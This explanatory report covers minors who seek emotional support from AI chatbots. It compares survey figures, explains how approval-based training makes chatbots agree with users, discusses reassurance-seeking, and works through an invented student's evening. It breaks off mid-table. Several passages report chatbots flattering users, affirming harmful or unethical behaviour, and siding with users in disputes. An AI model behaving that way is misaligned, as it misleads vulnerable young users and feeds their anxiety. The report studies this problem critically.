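# Minors who ask AI chatbots for emotional support: the conversations, their effects and protective design

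## Which young people ask chatbots for emotional support, and why

Minors (people under 18) use AI chatbots mostly to look things up and get help with schoolwork, but some also write to them about how they feel. An emotional support request is a message that seeks comfort, encouragement, reassurance or advice about feelings or relationships. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He also has chatbots write practice questions for him.

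### Four kinds of system

A minor using a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, can ask about algebra and then about a quarrel with a friend without changing programs.

Companion chatbots act as a friend, a partner or a character. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, describes the two best-known, Character.AI and Replika. On Character.AI, users invent personas or talk to existing ones, such as celebrities and anime figures. Replika offers a personal "friend" or "partner" that remembers earlier conversations, and users can change its looks. Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links to teenagers' suicides.

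Teams design therapeutic apps to improve wellbeing, often for a particular group. The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* covers REALbot, which chats over Facebook and Instagram with rural LGBTQ+ people aged 14 to 19, and Alongside, which middle and high schools in Texas and New Mexico have used. The evidence for such apps can be limited. Twenty people who tried REALbot for a week liked it, but their isolation and depressive symptoms did not change significantly.

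School tutoring tools, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, run on the same sort of language model as other chatbots, with instructions to teach. The school usually picks the product and teachers can often read the transcripts, so an adult may read what a pupil confides in the tool, even if the pupil hasn't considered that possibility.

In a survey of 13- to 24-year-olds by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation, 69% of those who had used generative AI for their mental health had used tools not designed for that purpose. The discussion below therefore focuses mostly on general-purpose chatbots.

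### How a chatbot produces a reply

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, so it can give a frightened teenager an unkind or useless answer. Developers then train it to give answers that people approve of, which makes it behave like an assistant.

In the standard method, raters read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to these choices, so that the chance of reply A beating reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. Reply A has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal and a 73% chance if its score is one point higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its replies earn high scores.

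Those scores record what a rater liked while reading. Suppose a girl writes that her friend took a day to answer and must hate her. The chatbot could agree that the friend has treated her badly, or it could respond just as kindly but ask whether the friend might have been busy. If raters choose the agreeing reply six times in ten, it scores about 0.4 points higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards agreement in every similar conversation. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a habit in the chatbot. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter the user sycophancy.

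Users' ratings can make chatbots more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people, and the company later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Developers can counter this, for instance by having a second model grade replies against written rules. But the tendency to flatter remains, and it matters when users ask for advice about other people. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), found that chatbots affirmed unethical, harmful or illegal behaviour more often than humans did. It also found that advice from a sycophantic model left participants, who were adults, less willing to take responsibility and apologise.

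A chatbot's replies depend partly on its training and partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator, meaning the company that runs the product, writes this prompt. It can make the same model act as a patient maths tutor or a jealous boyfriend, and can account for much of the difference between a companion and a tutoring tool. Many operators also add a risk classifier, a separate model that reads messages and flags signs of danger such as talk of suicide. When it flags one, the operator's software can show a helpline number, pass the conversation to a more cautious model or alert a person.

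### How common the requests are

RAND, a US research organisation, surveyed people aged 12 to 21 twice in 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the surveys, carried out in February and March. Of the 2,125 young people contacted through two panels that recruit households at random, 1,058 answered. The key question was whether they had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. After weighting to match the population, 13.1% had.

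McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) invited 1,727 members of one of those panels in November for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, and 1,009 responded. This time the share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports this as a rise of more than 40% in a year, though the two rounds were only about nine months apart.

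Both percentages include adults aged 18 to 21, whose rate of use barely changed, from 22.2% in the first survey to 24.1% in the second. Among minors, the rate rose from about 8% in early 2025 to about 16% in November, or some 4 million people aged 12 to 17. Minors accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase in the number of users.

That doubling may partly reflect differences between the two surveys. The November question added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which could cover a pupil's ordinary worry before an exam. It also replaced "generative AI" with "AI chatbots" and named more products, including Character.AI. The minors in the second sample were also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 48% of the minors in the first survey and 34% in the second, and they ask for support less often than 15- to 17-year-olds do. The change in age mix accounts for only about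 one percentage point of the rise. It is unclear how much the new wording added.

Regular use did not grow. In both surveys, between 8% and 9% of all 12- to 21-year-olds asked chatbots for advice at least monthly. Among those who had ever asked for advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, because more young people had tried it but hardly ever did it. In November, 10.8% of those who had ever asked did so at least weekly and another 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, so the daily group was about one young person in a hundred.

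The Pew Research Center's figure for the same autumn is lower. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, each paired with a parent, in September and October 2025. The researchers asked teenagers who used chatbots whether they had ever used one for each of eight purposes. Of these users, 18% said they had used one to get "emotional support or advice". That is 12% of all teenagers, because 36% did not use chatbots or had not heard of them. Among all teenagers, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork and 16% for casual conversation.

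The result from England is much lower again. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 24,132 students gave during the school day between February and May 2025. Most were aged 11 to 18, and the mean age was 14.0. Only 662 (2.7%) had used an AI platform for mental health support in the past year. The sample is large but not random, because the schools, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, took part by invitation.

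### Why the figures disagree

The surveys do not support the conclusion that American teenagers confide in chatbots seven times as often as English ones.

Age explains part of the gap between the English and RAND figures. Use rises through the late teens, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that it stays high in young adulthood. A sample that runs up to 21 will therefore show a higher figure than one that stops at 17. Part of the gap also comes from timing. The English students answered in the same months as RAND's first respondents, so the fair comparison is between 2.7% and RAND's figure of about 8% for minors, which reduces the gap from sevenfold to threefold.

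Wording probably explains most of the remaining difference between the estimates. Suppose a boy panics the night before an exam and asks ChatGPT for a plan to get through it. He would answer yes to RAND's question because he asked for advice while nervous. He might answer yes or no to Pew's question about "emotional support or advice". In the English survey, he would be asked which kinds of mental health support he had accessed, with AI platforms in a list that ran from websites to specialist services. He would select AI only if he thought of his exam plan as mental health support, and most boys would not. Okechukwu and colleagues say that this framing may have made their estimate conservative.

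A second figure from the same country is much higher, and wording does not obviously explain the difference. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) reports that a quarter of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had turned to AI chatbots for help. The charity, which works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 of them. According to its *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, it counted chatbots as a form of online mental health support used in the past year, so it also framed the matter as support. The charity left out 11- and 12-year-olds and asked about online sources in particular, but it is hard to see how those differences produce a ninefold gap. Until someone reconciles the two results, the figure for England is best given as between 3% and 25%.

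Other widely reported figures cover more than emotional support. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers had used a companion at least once, but only 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. For adults, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%.

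| What someone wants to know | Figure | Source and sample |
|---|---|---|
| How many teenagers say they have ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% | McClain and colleagues: US, ages 13 to 17 |
| The same, among teenagers who use chatbots | 18% | McClain and colleagues: US, ages 13 to 17 |
| How many minors have ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | about 16% | Calculated from McBain and colleagues: US, ages 12 to 17 |
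| How many young people do so at least monthly | about 8% | McBain and colleagues: US, ages 12 to 21 |
| How many students count a chatbot among the mental health support they used in the past year | 2.7% | Okechukwu and colleagues: England, mostly ages 11 to 18 |
| How many teenagers turned to a chatbot as online mental health support in the past year | 25% | Youth Endowment Fund: England and Wales, ages 13 to 17 |

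The 18% figure is the starting point for estimating how many of a general-purpose chatbot's teenage users will send such a message. These surveys all count people, so they don't show what share of messages or conversations are of this kind.

Ratings of helpfulness differ just as much, and the answer options matter here too. In the two RAND surveys, 92.7% and then 91.7% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. In November, only 25.0% chose "very helpful" and 66.7% chose "somewhat"; the only other option was "not helpful". The English students could also choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and 31.4% did, while 55.9% chose "helpful" and 12.8% chose "unhelpful". A lukewarm user therefore counts as satisfied in the RAND survey but not in the English one. McBain and colleagues add that high ratings may reflect sycophancy more than good advice. That seems right, because a user who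 rates a flattering reply as helpful is giving the same kind of approval that trained the model to flatter.

### Who asks more often

Young people who are already struggling are more likely to ask chatbots for emotional support, and this is the best-supported pattern. In England, students who were often lonely had 1.58 times the odds of using AI for support (the share who did divided by the share who did not). The odds were 1.39 times as high for those who had ever harmed themselves and 1.87 times as high for those who often went short of food. These comparisons hold the other measured characteristics constant. Students with higher depression and anxiety scores also used AI for support more. In RAND's November survey, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% overall. Operators can expect the minors who send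 these messages to be worse off, on average, than their other young users.

In the November survey, the odds of asking chatbots for emotional support were 2.84 times as high for people aged 15 to 17 as for those aged 12 to 14. But nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported by NPR.

Most of the surveys found differences by ethnicity, but the patterns varied. Pew found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. In England, students from every minority ethnic group reported more use than White students, and Asian students' odds of use were more than three times those of White students. RAND's first survey found no significant ethnic difference in use, and in its November survey Black respondents were not overrepresented among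 those who had ever asked. Among those who had asked, Black respondents were much more likely than White respondents to do so monthly, but this group included only 16 Black respondents.

Sex does not reliably predict which young people ask chatbots for emotional support. Girls and young women had about twice the odds of boys and young men in RAND's November survey, but the spring survey found no significant difference, and Pew found that boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates and for much the same purposes. Trans and gender-diverse students in England were more likely to seek this support, with 2.24 times the odds.

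### The reasons young people give

Surveys of this kind provide little information about motives. To learn more about them, Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving spoke with 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026. Nineteen were high school students in focus groups. Some of these students did not use chatbots for support, and some firmly opposed doing so. The researchers interviewed the other 11 individually because they did use chatbots for support. They deliberately included many LGBTQ+ young people and young people of colour. Hopelab identified six reasons for seeking support from chatbots, but the conversations do not show how common each one is.

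Some of the young people used chatbots to spare their friends. One switched to a chatbot when a friend who had just gone through a break-up could no longer stand to hear about anyone's relationship trouble. Others feared that a listener would judge them or use a secret against them. One teenage girl asked a chatbot about her body because she did not feel judged there. Others felt better understood by a chatbot. A young Black woman wrote to ChatGPT about racial slights that she thought her white best friend would not understand.

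The chatbots' availability mattered a lot at night. One young woman asked at four in the morning how to manage stress and got a grounding exercise. Some people wanted a neutral party to tell them whether they were in the wrong, since their friends would take their side. Others found the chatbot's advice more usable. Before a tense soccer match, a teenage boy's father told him to focus on the game, while the chatbot gave him steps for calming down, which he said helped.

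Hopelab's examples of three of these reasons (sparing others, feeling understood and constant availability) all come from people aged 18 to 22. The teenagers it quotes talk about judgement, practical advice and flattery. Applying those three reasons to minors therefore assumes, plausibly, that a 15-year-old is much like a 19-year-old in this respect. A lack of anyone to talk to also appears in the survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation, where 65% of the 13- to 24-year-olds who used AI this way said they had nobody they trusted to confide in.

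Sycophancy is a problem for two of these reasons. One young adult praised ChatGPT because "it knows what you want to hear", but a teenage girl saw the same quality as a danger, asking why anyone with a chatbot that always agrees would talk to a person who might not. Sycophancy is an even bigger problem for young people who want a neutral judge. The chatbot hears only one side of the quarrel, its training rewards it for winning the user's approval, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it will too often side with the user. Designers who want to preserve what young people value should keep the chatbot's patience, practical detail and lack of scorn, but be wary of its agreement.

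### Whom they tell

In RAND's November survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. Another 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician; some had told both. These percentages are based on 184 users, of whom 106 were minors. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference by age, but with so few people, the survey could have missed a considerable difference between minors and young adults in either direction.

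The finding concerns only whether young people tell others about using the chatbot. A girl who has told her mother about her panic attacks may still not mention that she asked ChatGPT about them. Of the 662 students in the English survey who used AI for support, all but 52 (92.1%) had also had some other kind of support in the past year, and 46.1% had used formal services. Even so, 63.2% of those who answered wanted more support than they had.

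McBain and colleagues did not ask why people kept quiet. One likely reason is that they expected disapproval. Pew found that 58% of parents would not be OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and only 18% would. Another likely reason is that the subject never comes up. In the same Pew survey, 42% of parents said they never talk with their teenager about chatbots. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

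An operator therefore cannot assume that a parent or doctor knows about the conversation, even when the minor is already in someone's care. It also cannot assume that the minor understands who else might see the conversation. One young adult told Hopelab that it felt safe to talk to ChatGPT about things that were hard to tell anyone, because "you can just delete a ChatGPT log." Deleting a chat clears it from the user's screen, but the company may keep a copy for some time, and that copy could be exposed in a data breach.

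## How these conversations unfold, from schoolwork to reassurance

### What minors type

Surveys depend on what young people remember and are willing to report. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux and colleagues, 2026) uses more direct evidence, the text that 3,363 American minors typed into chatbot apps on their phones and tablets between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura.

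About 69% of the children were aged 13 to 17, 24% were younger, and the ages of the rest are unknown. Parents entered the birth years, and some are clearly wrong, since eight participants were listed as one year old.

The study covers 42,355 user-app-days, each made up of everything one child typed into one app on one day. Use was very uneven. The median child had four user-app-days on record, while the busiest had 364. The median user-app-day held six messages and the longest held 2,865.

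The team drew up 11 themes and had an OpenAI model label each user-app-day. A day could get several labels, and a single instance was enough for each. Two labels cover emotional support, one for sadness, anxiety and loneliness and the other for anger and frustration. The threshold for these was low, since one sample message the researchers wrote for the anger label is "My parents are so annoying." "Social practice" means getting help with a real conversation, such as telling parents about a bad grade. Friend-like talk means chatting to the app as if to a person, for instance by asking how its day is going.

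Two people checked the labelling by hand. Each labelled 200 user-app-days, including 40 that both labelled. On those 40, they agreed 80% of the time overall and 96.1% of the time label by label. The second figure is inflated because most labels are absent on most days, so two coders who rarely apply a label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The average kappa was 0.704, which means the coders achieved about 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

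The researchers then compared the model's labels with settled human labels for 360 days. The model's macro-F1 score, which is the average of its F1 scores for all themes, was 0.807. For each theme, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's labels that were right and R is the share of true cases it found. That overall score is respectable, but it is weak evidence about emotional support in particular. If the 360 days were a random sample, only about 11 would have involved sadness or anxiety, and about five would have involved anger.

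| Theme | Share of minors who did it at least once | Share of user-app-days | Average user-app-days per minor who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, including schoolwork | 83.1% | 62.2% | 9.4 |
| Friend-like talk | 25.3% | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| Violence, mostly in stories and role-play | 20.9% | 15.3% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 16.2% | 15.1% | 11.8 |
| Social practice | 15.4% | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| Romantic role-play | 14.8% | 8.4% | 7.1 |
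| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12.4% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| Support with anger or frustration | 8.2% | 1.5% | 2.3 |

The last column is calculated from the counts that Maheux and colleagues report. A minor who sought help with sadness or anxiety did so on about three user-app-days in nine months, compared with about twelve for one who engaged in sexual role-play. This fits RAND's finding that most young people who have asked a chatbot for advice about their feelings do it rarely. The two columns of percentages are easy to confuse. Aura's press release (2026) gives 62% as the share of children who use AI as a tool, but that is the share of user-app-days, and the share of children is 83%.

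More than 250 of the 417 minors who sought help with sadness or anxiety did so in ChatGPT, as did more than 450 of the 852 who talked to a chatbot as a friend. Minors used companion apps mostly for role-play. Maheux and colleagues suggest the figures may be low partly because some children deal with distress within the role-play, without asking for help.

Survey results give a very different impression. NPR reports that The Jed Foundation surveyed 5,500 people aged 9 to 17 in schools, and nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Much of the gap probably comes from feelings that users don't mention in their messages. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that when she has too many tasks, she asks a chatbot to put them in order. She would count as overwhelmed in the survey, but her message would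 probably look like a request for a to-do list, and a model classifying it would label it as tool use.

### Schoolwork and feelings on the same day

Minors often used an app only as a tool on a given day. But on days when they sought emotional support, practised a social situation or chatted as if to a friend, they often used the same app as a tool too. Most conversations with a homework assistant will therefore contain no emotional request, but many of the requests it does receive will come from someone who is also doing homework.

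The overlap is less striking than it sounds because tool use appears on 62% of all user-app-days, so even an unrelated theme would share a day with it about 62% of the time. Tool use and a theme can also appear on the same day in separate conversations, as when a boy asks about fractions in the afternoon and loneliness at night.

Children typed most on days with violent content, followed by days with sexual role-play, romantic role-play and then emotional support. According to Aura, they typed substantially more on days with any of these themes than on typical days of tool use. Maheux and colleagues treat the word count as a rough measure of engagement, but it covers everything typed into the app that day, including any homework. A single sad remark is also enough for a day to be labelled as emotional support, and a day with more typing offers more chances for one. The method therefore accounts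 for part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because explaining a falling-out takes more words than asking a factual question.

The biggest limitation is that the keyboard recorded only the child's side, so the data cannot show whether a chatbot prompted a child to confide, responded well or changed the subject. The sample is also limited to children whose parents pay to monitor them, and these children could switch the keyboard off, most likely before the conversations they least wanted anyone to see. The study left out voice chats, chatbots inside apps such as Snapchat, and anything typed in a web browser. Many pupils do their homework in a browser on a laptop, so the schoolwork data are incomplete too. The 12.4% is best read as a low estimate for minors who use chatbots.

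Records from tutoring tools could fill some of these gaps because they contain both sides of the conversation. *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) draws on 3,297 dialogues in which students worked on science problems. Its coding scheme has one category for students who share their personal situation with the chatbot and another for emotions about the chatbot or the task, alongside more expected categories such as asking for the answer outright.

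In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang (2025) tracked moods over 16,986 turns between 261 American undergraduates and PyTutor, an AI tutor. Three language models estimated how pleasant and how intense the student's feelings were at each turn. Students were mostly in a mildly positive mood. Their emotional states were short, and the positive ones lasted slightly longer than the rest but were easily disrupted. These findings rest on the models' guesses about university students. If school pupils are similar, a burst of frustration over a problem will usually pass within a few turns, and a tutoring tool should pay more attention to a bad mood that lasts longer.

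Minors may also talk to a chatbot as a friend just to try it out. In *Participatory Development and Pilot Testing of an Adolescent Health Promotion Chatbot*, many adolescents began with small talk, and they did this much more when they used the chatbot on their own phones with no researcher present. Some of the quarter of minors who chatted to an app as a friend may only have been testing it. Other minors are sincere when they talk to a chatbot this way. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among children with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help. She also points out that a general-purpose chatbot can become a companion in private use, even if nobody designed it as one.

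### Four reasons a student can't get going

A student might naturally type "I can't make myself do this" in the middle of homework. This can describe at least four different problems, and a reply that suits one may be useless or harmful for another.

Some students don't know how to start an assignment. "Write an essay on *Macbeth*" involves a dozen smaller tasks, and even a willing student gets stuck if they can't identify the first. This is the problem chatbots are best suited to, because they can break up a task in seconds. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews interview studies in which people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often used AI to start, organise and plan tasks, and to manage their emotions.

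In one survey study, adolescents who had more trouble with planning, emotional control and holding back impulses were more likely to use generative AI, and found it more useful for schoolwork. *AI Chatbots and Cognitive Control*, which covers research of this kind by Klarin and colleagues, reports that the participants were 744 adolescents aged 12 to 19, in two samples. Chatbots may help students who plan badly, or these students may let the chatbot do the planning and get no better at it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

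Other students are exhausted. They know the first step, but they slept five hours and have been at school, practice and work since seven. A neat plan makes things worse because it adds a list of things they are failing to do. They need to stop, do less, or ask a teacher for more time. A late hour can suggest exhaustion, as can trouble doing things the student normally enjoys. If that trouble lasts for weeks, it can be a sign of depression rather than a homework problem.

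A student who avoids schoolwork out of dread looks lazy from the outside. The student has energy for other things and knows where to begin, but opening the worksheet brings dread and closing it brings relief. That relief makes closing it more likely next time, and the student never finds out whether the work was as bad as it felt. Anything that makes escape easier strengthens the habit, including a chatbot that fills in the worksheet. A long, pleasant conversation about how to plan the evening can do the same. Briefly attempting the work helps, even if the student does only one problem and does it badly.

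The last group believe they are no good. Effort looks pointless to a student who is sure of failing, and neither a plan nor a rest changes that. Praise does little because the student can tell the chatbot would say it to anyone, but evidence from the student's own work is harder to dismiss.

An adult case shows how easily this belief can be mistaken for a lack of skill. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s, given the name Hailey, who had an anxiety disorder and depression. At university, Hailey had written essays quickly and well without AI. After about two years of using ChatGPT, she said she stared at the screen and couldn't write a sentence. When asked in therapy whether she had lost competence or confidence, she decided it was confidence. She could then remind herself of everything she had written before.

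A teenager may have no such record to look back on. The 17-year-old whom NPR interviewed has used chatbots since eighth grade. Armstrong suggests that Hailey might have fared worse if she had started earlier, which is a reasonable guess but is based on a single patient.

A student may have all four problems in the same evening, but asking what happens when they open the assignment is usually enough to tell which is strongest. One student will say they don't understand what they're supposed to do, another that they read the same line over and over, another that they feel sick and close it, and another that they'll only get it wrong. Mistaking avoidance for exhaustion usually does more harm than the reverse. Telling an exhausted student to take five small steps wastes a little time, but telling an avoidant one to rest and not worry rewards the avoidance. A chatbot trained on human approval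 is likely to make this second mistake because the advice sounds kind.

### Why reassurance can keep anxiety going

The 15-year-old who was afraid of failing his chemistry test told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA [grade point average] still be fine?" He said his friends also turn to chatbots when they are stressed.

The question about grades can be answered with arithmetic. If a test counts for 5% of a course, scoring 50 instead of the hoped-for 90 lowers the course grade by 0.05 × 40, or two points. Some students hear this and go back to revising, because they only wanted the information. A student who asks again ten minutes later wants to feel certain, and the calculation can't make him certain because he might still fail.

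Clinical psychologists draw much the same line. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, define excessive reassurance seeking as turning to someone who may have threat-relieving information in order to feel more certain of being safe. They define support seeking as asking for encouragement or help in coping with distress. "Tell me I won't fail" is a request for reassurance, while "I'm scared, help me get through tonight" is a request for support. They interviewed 20 British adults who sought reassurance excessively, ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and ten with health anxiety. None of the participants with health anxiety reported seeking support.

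Seeking reassurance can become a harmful habit. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that reassurance lowers anxiety, and the relief makes the person more likely to ask next time. Many people then begin to doubt whether the answer was accurate or sincere, so the anxiety returns and they ask again. The habit is hard for the person to notice because each answer helps in the short term.

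Reassurance may also block learning. In exposure therapy, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, patients face what they fear without doing the things that normally calm them. When the disaster they expect doesn't happen, they learn that they were safe. They also learn that they can tolerate uncertainty. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that reassurance can end the uncertainty before this learning happens. A student who gets a promise that the test will be fine, and then passes, can credit the promise, so the next test is just as frightening.

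With people, the cycle tends to weaken, because a mother who has answered the same question six times gets tired or cross, or notices what is going on. According to Zaboski and colleagues, a chatbot answers at once, costs nothing to ask, does not tire and often sounds surer than a relative would. The user can also rephrase the question until the answer fits the worry exactly. A sycophantic model may also go along with the fear, listing unlikely ways it could come true before saying something soothing.

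Hailey's use of ChatGPT followed this pattern closely. She asked it to predict her grades on admission assessments and whether graduate schools would accept her. The predictions distressed her, but she found it hard to stop asking. She knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" Blunt answers didn't end the cycle because she needed reassurance about those too. Armstrong notes that the exchanges had no stopping point, whereas friends or family might have grown tired or recognised that their answers were making things worse.

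The best evidence that this happens to minors concerns parents. Clinicians use the term "family accommodation" for the changes parents make to spare a child anxiety in the short term. *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* reports that reassurance is among the most frequent kinds. In *Bidirectional Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Youth Anxiety During Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment*, Bertelsen, Himle and Håland (2022) followed 73 Norwegians aged 12 to 18 with anxiety disorders through ten sessions of group therapy. At each session, the parents rated their own accommodation and the young people rated their anxiety.

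When a parent's accommodation was one standard deviation above its usual level, the child's anxiety at the next session was 0.11 standard deviations higher. The child's anxiety had about twice as large an effect on the parent's later accommodation, at 0.23. Anxious children lead their parents to reassure them, and the reassurance seems to make the children slightly more anxious.

That effect is small, and it reflects more than reassurance. Of the questionnaire's 13 items, one covers how often the parent reassured the child, as *Moderating Effects of Age and Gender* shows, and others cover such things as changing the family routine. The treatment also aimed to reduce both accommodation and anxiety, and both fell during it, so each would partly predict the other even if neither caused the other.

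There is less evidence on chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that among patients seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic, those with anxiety disorders used chatbots more, even after adjustment for age and sex. It leaves open whether this feeds reassurance seeking. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, an opinion paper, cites research linking frequent use of calming apps to higher everyday anxiety, but anxious people also have more reason to use such apps. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on. They also think their argument is strongest for OCD.

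The mechanism is well established as a clinical account of anxiety disorders and has modest support in adolescents, but it is untested for a healthy 15-year-old asking a chatbot about an exam. Asking twice whether things will be all right is normal, and most students who do it will sit the test and forget about it. It makes sense for designers to watch for repeated requests with no new information in between. Refusing to answer is a poor remedy. Halldorsson and Salkovskis note that withholding reassurance can strongly distress people with OCD, and they are interested in helping patients ask for support instead.

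### An invented example: one student's evening

In this invented example, a 15-year-old girl with a chemistry test in the morning spends the evening in one long conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

At 7:10 she pastes in a problem about aluminium reacting with chlorine and asks how to tell which will run out first. The chatbot explains, and she gets the answer right. The conversation so far is schoolwork, and the topic suggests a high school student, but an adult retaking chemistry could have sent the same message.

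The request first changes at 7:40, when she stops asking for an explanation and writes "can you just do 4 to 9 for me". Her attempts at questions 2 and 3 were both wrong. She might be lost, bored or short of time, and nothing she has typed so far shows which.

At 8:25 she writes, "i have a test on this tomorrow and i cant make myself start the review sheet". This is the second change in the conversation, from answers to motivation. Her message reveals a deadline and an obstacle other than chemistry, but any of the four problems could explain it. In her next message, she says she has opened the sheet five times and feels sick each time. This suggests avoidance, because she knows where to begin but keeps backing away.

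The third change comes at 9:15, when she asks "will i be ok if i fail". This is a reasonable question, and the chatbot can answer it fairly once she says how much the test counts for. But by 9:40 she has asked it twice more, the last time as "are you sure", though neither her grade nor the test has changed. She is now seeking reassurance, and the only way to detect this is to compare the messages, because each one looks like a first question on its own.

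At 10:30 she writes "everyone else gets this, im just stupid". The subject has shifted for the fourth time, now from the test to herself. The chatbot has some evidence against what she says, since she solved the problem from 7:10 once she understood the method. In three hours of messages she hasn't mentioned anyone who is helping her, though someone may be.

At 11:20 she types "what's the point". She could mean the point of the review sheet, of trying at school or of being alive. After the first chemistry problem, the same words would most likely have been a grumble. Now they follow an evening of dread, repeated pleas for certainty and self-contempt. This does not show that she is thinking of suicide, but *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that young people tend to use indirect language about distress and to disclose it over several sessions, and that chatbots miss euphemistic references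 to suicide. The chatbot has good reason to find out what she means, and too little information to assume either that she is grumbling or that she is suicidal.

The model has no way to determine whether a parent is in the next room, whether she has ever hurt herself, or whether she said the same thing to a friend an hour ago. It has no information that it is 11:20 at night unless the software supplies the time. Depending on how the operator built the product, it may not even have access to everything she typed. If she had sent her last message in a new chat, a model without memory of earlier chats would have received only those three words. A risk classifier that reads one message at a time receives only those words even when she stays in the same conversation.

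## What is known about the effects on wellbeing

Minors who ask chatbots for emotional support are, on average, more distressed than other minors. This could be because chatbots distress them or because distressed children have more reason to ask. Researchers can start to separate the two explanations by following the same children over time, but to do so properly they need to choose at random who gets a chatbot. They have done little of either with minors.

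### Surveys at one point in time

In the largest survey, 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) answered anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 8,408 of them had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. Of these, 57.7% had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the other students.

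"Serious" means that a student scored above a clinical cut-off on a questionnaire about emotional symptoms, which is not a diagnosis. The two percentages imply that about 35% of the whole sample scored that high.

Of the students who had asked a chatbot for emotional support, 57.7% had serious problems, compared with 29.2% of those who had not, a ratio of 1.98. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.91 to 2.04, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This is the same finding as distressed students being more likely to ask chatbots. In the same counts, about 35% of students with serious problems had asked one, compared with about 14% of those without.

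Such a ratio can arise even if chatbots have no effect. In a hypothetical school, 60% of the 1,000 lonely students have serious emotional problems, compared with 20% of the 3,000 other students. Lonely students ask chatbots for support more often, but asking has no effect on any student's emotional problems.

| Students | Asked a chatbot | Serious problems among those who asked | Did not ask | Serious problems among those who did not |
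|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 400 | 240 (60%) | 600 | 360 (60%) |
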